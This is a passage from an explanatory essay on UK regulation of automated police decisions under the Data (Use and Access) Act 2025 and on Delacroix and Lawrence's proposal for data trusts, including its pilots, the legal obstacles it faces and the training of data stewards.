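Liberty objected more fundamentally that there is little evidence that people can meaningfully correct algorithms at all. If that is right, a better definition wouldn't help much. But Veale describes mixed evidence from policing, where officers in some roles follow software closely and others strongly dislike it. The report also mentions French administrative law, which has rules for any decision involving algorithmic processing, however much a human contributes. This avoids the argument over the word "solely", but it covers many decisions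 where the software hardly mattered. The commission did not recommend copying it.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did part of what the commission recommended. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The same test applies to police and other organisations. Ministers can make regulations about what kinds of involvement qualify, but the Act does not itself require a reviewer to have the authority, competence or time to disagree. The involvement of the officer with 40 scores should fail the test, though a court might have to confirm this.

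The same Act relaxed the rules for solely automated decisions. Companies and most public bodies used to need a contract, explicit consent or legal authority to make them. They can now make most such decisions if they tell the people affected and let them respond, get a human to intervene, and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as data about health or ethnicity.

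The police can now also make solely automated decisions without specific legal authority, unless the decision uses sensitive data, in which case they need explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the decision. They must normally offer the same safeguards as other organisations. They can withhold these for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a human must then meaningfully reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

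The new definition may therefore cover more decisions, but the law forbids fewer of those it covers. Facial recognition stays under the stricter rule because it uses biometric data. A reoffending score based only on someone's arrest record could come under the looser rule, even though it might affect what happens to them more than facial recognition would. This is a mixed result for the commission, which asked for the definition as part of a package to strengthen protection.

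Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* now calls for a named, accountable person behind every AI-assisted decision, so its demand no longer depends on whether the decision was solely automated. Naming someone makes it easier to assign blame afterwards, but it doesn't give that person more time to consider the decision.

### Who makes the choices and who can explain them

Even a careful officer works with choices that somebody has already built into the software. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 suspects, of whom 100 will go on to commit a serious offence. On one setting it flags 200 people, 70 of them correctly. On a stricter setting it flags 90, 45 of them correctly. The stricter setting makes 100 mistakes instead of 160 and wrongly flags 85 fewer people, but it misses 25 more of those who go on to offend. A police force cannot use a statistical test to decide which setting is better, because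 the answer depends on how it weighs the harm of wrongly flagging someone against the harm of missing someone who will offend.

HART's developers chose to treat underestimating a suspect's risk as a worse mistake than overestimating it. When a police force buys software, the supplier may make such choices without anyone in the force noticing. South Wales Police's deputy chief constable said that its facial recognition software came as a "sealed box" and that the force had no input into it, although the force persuaded the supplier, NEC, to add a filter for gender.

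The commission held that public bodies should never outsource such choices, including how to define the problem. It proposed a procurement code for criminal justice, with a legal duty to follow it and credible enforcement. Procurement is a good time to intervene because the buyer can still insist on access for auditors or the power to change settings, which may be very difficult after signing.

A small police force may have nobody who can negotiate those terms, and Durham eventually found even its own model too demanding to maintain. The commission recommended investing in public-sector expertise and involving outside groups in the decisions. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who gave evidence, warned that impact assessments could produce a lot of form-filling and little change. A code would need people who can judge the quality of a supplier's answers.

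PoliceAI could supply some of that expertise. It will test commercial products, adjust them for British policing and help forces buy together. Chief officers will remain responsible for the ethical judgments about whether to use a tool. PoliceAI's laboratory could work out the error rates for both settings in the example above, but a chief constable would still have to choose between them, and accepting the supplier's default would leave that choice to the supplier.

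Police forces have guidance on responsible AI, but the commission wanted a binding code. Webster told Statewatch that his office had found "no evidence" of forces following the national model for deciding whether to buy new technology. The government plans to centralise police procurement, which Parliament is starting to examine. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), MPs opened an investigation on 25 November into how police adopt technology and whether it delivers the promised benefits.

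The commission thought individual rights to an explanation were unlikely to help much in criminal justice, where the state has far more power than the suspect and legal aid is shrinking. Edwards called the belief that such rights could regulate a whole system a "transparency fallacy". The commission still wanted every system to be able to produce an explanation for each output, and it asked Parliament to give people dealing with the police the same right to information about a system's logic that they have elsewhere.

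The two views are compatible if explanations have other uses. A right to an explanation helps only people who know about it, ask, understand the answer and can afford to act on it. An explanation built into the system can also help an officer decide whether to trust a score, or a lawyer decide whether to go to court. The commission also wanted explanations of how the whole system behaves, so that outsiders could find patterns that no single suspect would see. It hoped disclosure duties would encourage developers to build systems people can understand.

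The barrister Matthew Lavy told the commission that requiring an explanation for every component would rule out most current machine learning. The commission did not fully answer him. It acknowledged that researchers had no agreed way to measure how good an explanation is, and that a simplified account may misrepresent what the model does. Without a standard, a supplier could satisfy the requirement with a plausible list of factors. The commission could have said that some systems are too opaque for decisions about someone's liberty, but it did not.

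On launch day, Delacroix suggested that designers should document how they design their systems. This avoids part of the problem, because a designer can record who chose the definition of a serious offence, why the model includes postcodes and which errors the team decided to tolerate, even if nobody can trace the model's calculations. Such a record would help a buyer or an auditor, and would show whether the supplier had made a choice that the police should have made. A suspect could not learn from it why the software rated them as high risk, so it can't replace the explanation of a particular decision.

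Generative AI, which produces text and other material, has made the question more urgent. About 40% of the tools that Probable Futures mapped use it for at least one task, such as summarising documents. PoliceAI plans to extend its trials of tools for handling digital evidence to all forces in 2027. Evdoxia Taka, a researcher who works with the project, told Statewatch that generative AI could accidentally add something to a witness statement and make a weak case look strong enough to charge. A general account of how the model works would not reveal that mistake. A defence lawyer would need the original statement, and preferably a link from each sentence of the summary to the words it came from.

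## Data trusts and her other advice on data governance

The commission doubted that individual rights to an explanation would help many suspects. Delacroix has similar doubts about individual data rights in general. Later in 2019, she and Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, proposed that people pool those rights and appoint a trustee to use them.

### Why consent gives people little power

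Delacroix and Lawrence, in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), describe people as leaking data whenever they shop, travel or pick up a phone. A single fact may be harmless, but together these facts form a detailed picture that organisations use to make many small decisions, such as which adverts someone sees. Hardly any of these decisions is worth challenging in court, but over the years they can reduce a person's say in who they become.

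Consent offers little protection, because it usually means accepting the terms or going without the service. A large data controller has information about millions of people and employs staff to analyse it, while a data subject has to deal with many controllers, including data brokers they have never heard of.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that Britain kept a version of after Brexit, gives people rights against the organisations that control their data, but few people use them. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a study in which some large organisations reported that they had never received a request for a copy of someone's data, although the right was over 15 years old. A substantial proportion of the organisations studied did not comply with the law.

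Delacroix and Lawrence think that owning the data would not solve this, because an owner would still have to watch every use of it. Other people also have legitimate claims on the same data. The two compare it to a river that runs past several properties and that no single landowner controls.

### How a data trust works

Medieval landowners who left England on crusade transferred their land to someone who would look after it. Many came back to a dispute with the caretaker, and the Court of Chancery sided with the crusaders. Trust law grew out of these cases. A trustee holds rights for the benefit of other people, called beneficiaries.

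The members of a data trust usually both contribute the rights it holds and benefit from it. They join a trust whose founding terms suit them. One trust might favour medical research, another might try to earn its members money, and a third might share as little data as possible.

The members mainly pool their rights to get a copy of their data, to move it to another organisation (portability), and to have it erased. All three rights have limits. Portability covers only data that the person provided, and only if the controller relies on consent or a contract. A controller can sometimes refuse to erase data because it has an overriding legitimate interest in keeping it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021) gives the example of a school learning platform. A pupil could move their test answers elsewhere, but the company might claim its conclusions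 about how the pupil learns best as its intellectual property.

Trustees owe the members undivided loyalty, a stricter duty than taking reasonable care. They can charge for their work, but they can't otherwise profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with the members'. If members complain, the trustees have to prove that they acted properly, and a court can intervene.

Because of this duty, Delacroix and Lawrence reject the legal scholar Jack Balkin's proposal to make technology companies "information fiduciaries" for their users. Balkin points out that people with fiduciary duties can still make money, as doctors and lawyers do. Delacroix and Lawrence agree, but say that a doctor who profits from the drugs they prescribe breaches that duty. They think a company that earns money for shareholders from its users' data is in the same position.

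A trustee bargains by offering members' data to controllers who accept the trust's terms and withdrawing it from those who don't. Someone joining a social media platform would name their trust instead of clicking "accept", and the platform would follow the terms it had agreed with the trustee. The trustee could then check compliance by sending access requests. The GDPR gives controllers a month to answer them, but Delacroix and Lawrence want computers to answer them in milliseconds. The trustee needn't store the data, and leaving it where it is avoids creating one large target for hackers.

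Members can leave or switch trusts when their views change. This is difficult when a device has recorded several people at once, because the data of the person leaving is mixed with everyone else's. Delacroix and Lawrence let each trust set its own rules for separating the data.

They want many competing trusts so that people have a real choice and society can try out different rules. But larger trusts have more bargaining power. A supermarket has less reason to listen to 20 trusts with 50,000 members each than to one trust with a million. If members move to the strongest trust, it could become the kind of dominant organisation that trusts were supposed to counter. Small trusts could preserve some choice by negotiating together, but their members would have to agree on common terms.

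### An example from the NHS

In 2021 the NHS planned to collect patients' records from GP surgeries for planning and research. More than a million people opted out in a month, bringing the total to three million, and the NHS paused the programme. According to Devaney (2023), a health lawyer at the University of Manchester, opt-out rates ranged from 4% in the North East and Yorkshire to 7% in London, and people in their thirties were the most likely to opt out. Research using the remaining records could therefore be biased.

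Devaney leads the General Practice Data Trust, a pilot that asked people why they had opted out and whether a data trust would give them enough control to change their minds.

A data trust of 50,000 patients might allow university research but no commercial use. A cancer research team would apply to the trustee, who would check the project against the trust's terms, negotiate safeguards and monitor what the team did. The patients could support research they approved of without judging each study themselves.

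The trustee would need to get the terms right before releasing any data. Under the GDPR, researchers can refuse to erase data if losing it would seriously impair their study. A member who left the trust during a study might not be able to withdraw their data, so the threat of withdrawal would be weaker with researchers than with a shop or a social network.

### From the article to the pilots

The phrase "data trust" already had a looser meaning. A 2017 review for the government by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti had used it for any trustworthy arrangement for sharing data between organisations. In September 2019 Delacroix, Lawrence and Julian Huppert organised a workshop on the stricter legal version at Jesus College, Cambridge. *Data Trusts* (2019), a note of the discussion by the Alan Turing Institute and the Jesus College Intellectual Forum,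 warns of "trust-washing", or using the name for schemes that give people no meaningful say.

Hall then chaired a working group on legal mechanisms for data stewardship, which first met in December 2019. This is probably the group that one of Delacroix's biographies calls the Data Trusts Policy group. She and Lawrence were two of its 18 members. The UK AI Council, which advised the government, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, jointly published its report in March 2021. The group compared three ways of managing data:

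| | Data trust | Data cooperative | Contract or company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | A trustee acting for the members | The members, with equal stakes | The organisations sharing the data |
| Best suited to | People who want someone to bargain for them | People who want to run things together | Organisations that want to share data with each other |
| Main safeguard | A duty of loyalty that a court can enforce | Members' control | Agreed terms, often with an independent steward |
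| Position in 2021 | Still needed testing | Already in use | Already in use |

Trusts and cooperatives can look alike in practice, since a trust's terms may require the trustee to consult members constantly. The difference is that a court supervises a trust. The University of Birmingham's *Birmingham Law School researcher contributes to joint report on data trusts* announced Delacroix as a speaker at the report's launch and quoted her as saying that data trusts were "uniquely placed" to help marginalised and vulnerable groups. Her claim was untested, because the pilots had not yet begun.

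The Data Trusts Initiative, which Delacroix co-chaired, set out to test the idea. It was based in Cambridge's computer science department and had a donation from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. It began offering research grants in December 2020, invited pilot projects in July 2021 and announced the first two in March 2022, as University of Cambridge (2022) reported. The GP project was the third pilot:

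- **Brixham Data Trust.** Two architects, Natasha Nicholson and Pamela Charlick, wanted people in a Devon fishing town to decide together how to use local data, for example on health and the environment. Prospect Brixham's *Our Data Our Place* (2022) describes a year-long pilot with workshops and a data competition.
- **Born in Scotland Data Trust.** Jessica Bell of the University of Warwick led a project on data about pregnant women and their children in a long-term health study. Her team produced an animation and an infographic. In July 2023 it was still looking at how a trust "might work" in health research, according to University of Warwick's *Research Outputs* (2023).
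- **General Practice Data Trust.** Devaney's team ran surveys and interviews, held focus groups with the Patients Association, and published a first report. In January 2023 it was planning another on what patients' views meant for the technical systems that manage health data.

These accounts describe consultation and design, so Cambridge's phrase "real-world deployment" overstated the work. None mentions a trustee who had negotiated with a data controller or exercised a member's rights, and it is unclear whether any pilot became a working trust.

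Other projects had similar difficulties. Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021) includes a survey of 45 people who worked on data trusts or related subjects. Existing projects did many of the things a data trust should do but struggled to do all of them. GPAI, the international partnership on AI that commissioned the survey, identified the role of trustees as the clearest gap between theory and practice. Carmichael, Boniface and colleagues' *Response to the UK Government Call for Evidence on Data Intermediaries*, written for a 2025 consultation, describes a health data trust still under development at the University of Southampton. Hall was one of the team.

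### Law, money and members

Lawyers disagreed about whether a data trust was possible. A 2019 legal report for the Open Data Institute, which promotes data sharing, concluded that data could not be property of the kind a trust needs. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trust holds rights rather than things. A trustee who looks after a bank account holds a right to payment from the bank, and a data trustee would similarly hold rights against a data controller. This answers the property objection convincingly. The 2021 working group also accepted that almost any right can go into a trust, and two of its members came from Pinsent Masons, one of the firms behind the 2019 report.

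It is less clear whether people can transfer their data rights to someone else. In 2019 Delacroix and Lawrence thought the GDPR did not allow this for the rights of access, portability and erasure, and that lawmakers would have to intervene. In a later discussion with Delacroix, the trust lawyer Ben McFarlane suggested a workaround. The member would keep the right but declare that they held it on trust for the trustee, who would have to use the benefit according to the trust's terms. The right itself would not be transferred, so a ban on transfers would not apply.

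That workaround may satisfy a trust lawyer, but a company could still refuse to deal with the trustee. The UK Government's *Data intermediaries* (2025) says that British law neither prevents people from delegating these rights nor explicitly permits it. As a result, intermediaries are reluctant to make requests and controllers are reluctant to accept them. An Act of Parliament that explicitly permitted delegation would probably help data trusts more than the workaround does.

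Somebody also has to pay the trustee. A hypothetical trust that spends £300,000 a year on a trustee, a lawyer and an engineer would need £30 a year from each of 10,000 members, or £3 from each of 100,000. Small trusts would be expensive for their members, which is another problem for the plan to have many trusts. Charging the organisations that use the data would spare the members, but would give the trust a financial reason to approve more uses. Delacroix and Lawrence ask whether the public should fund trustees as it funds doctors. The government thinks that trusts lack enough commercial incentive to develop, so there may be very few without public money or donations.

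Most people may never join a data trust. Delacroix and Lawrence worry that trusts would then strengthen only those who already understand the risks. They suggest making large controllers tell people about trusts, or enrolling people in a publicly funded trust by default, as governments do with pensions, with reminders that they can leave or switch. They acknowledge that default enrolment is paternalistic and needs great caution. It would be especially awkward for the GP project, since its intended members have already opted out once. The three million opt-outs show that people will act when they care about the data, but choosing a trust takes more than the single decision to opt out, because people have to compare terms and believe a trustee's promises.

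Private bargaining might also give governments an excuse to regulate less. Delacroix and Lawrence intend trusts to work alongside regulation, with public-interest rules limiting what each trust can choose. The law might require every trust to share some health data, for example. Trusts could also help with enforcement, because a trustee who sent thousands of access requests would notice which companies ignored them. But a trustee bargains only for members, and someone who shares their genome also reveals information about siblings and cousins who never joined. Delacroix and Lawrence suggest family trusts as one approach but admit that these would not settle every dispute, so non-members would still depend on regulation.

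### Training data stewards

Delacroix has since turned to the shortage of people who could do the trustee's job. In *"Data steward" is just one of the missing 21st-century professions*, she points out that patients have doctors and people in legal trouble have lawyers, but almost nobody represents the public when organisations negotiate over its data. She wants universities to train independent data stewards who would negotiate for groups and monitor the agreements. She models the profession on law and medicine, but does not reserve the work for lawyers and wants stewards to have technical and ethical training as well.

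She argues that such stewards could have helped during the Covid-19 pandemic by negotiating limits on surveillance while allowing useful health data to be shared. That is plausible for a scheme that was already running and had many members, but a new one would have struggled to consult people in time. Stewards would also not automatically owe the duty that trust law imposes on trustees. Contracts or professional rules would have to provide that protection unless the stewards worked within trusts.

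The Data Empowerment Clinic at King's is Delacroix's attempt to start the profession of data stewardship. King's College London's *New Data Empowerment Clinic launches to tackle 'missing profession'* (2025) reports its launch on 23 October 2025, again with money from the McGovern Foundation. Suha Mohamed leads the clinic, which is part of Delacroix's Centre for Data Futures. Students from across the university train by working with organisations in education, health and the creative industries, though it is unclear who will employ them as stewards afterwards. A project might help residents use pollution data in a campaign, or help patients pool their records for research. The centre also developed teaching materials with the Mozilla Foundation.

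The centre has also published a policy brief on protecting the creative sector from the risks of AI, together with King's Information and Intellectual Property Hub and researchers from Sciences Po in Paris. In July 2026 it held a workshop to design a "Community Data Utility", which it presents as a new kind of institution for the AI age. The centre's next subject is the delegation of tasks to AI agents. According to King's College London, an event planned for February 2027 will cover how people could question and change what agents may do on their behalf.

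King's College London says only that she was invited to contribute to the Swiss-led International Computation and AI Network and the Aspen Institute's council, so her role in them is less clear.

### Police and court data

None of the three pilots used police or court data, and neither policing nor the courts are among the clinic's announced sectors. In their 2019 article, Delacroix and Lawrence discuss medical, social media, genetic, financial and loyalty card data. They mention crime only in passing, when they refer to the use of family DNA databases to identify serial killers.

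A data trust would also have little bargaining power over the police. Its trustee could not move a suspect's arrest record to another force or threaten to withdraw it. The closest example in the article is credit scoring, where the right to portability doesn't apply and agencies can usually refuse to erase data. Delacroix and Lawrence suggest a trust could still use its members' right to information to examine what the agencies do and press for better rules.

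Something similar might work for policing. If a few thousand of the 12,200 people whom Durham assessed with HART had requested their data through one organisation, it could have compared their scores, although the police could have withheld some details to protect investigations. Such an organisation would be more like a civil society group bringing complaints on behalf of many people, as the commission wanted, than a trustee negotiating terms.
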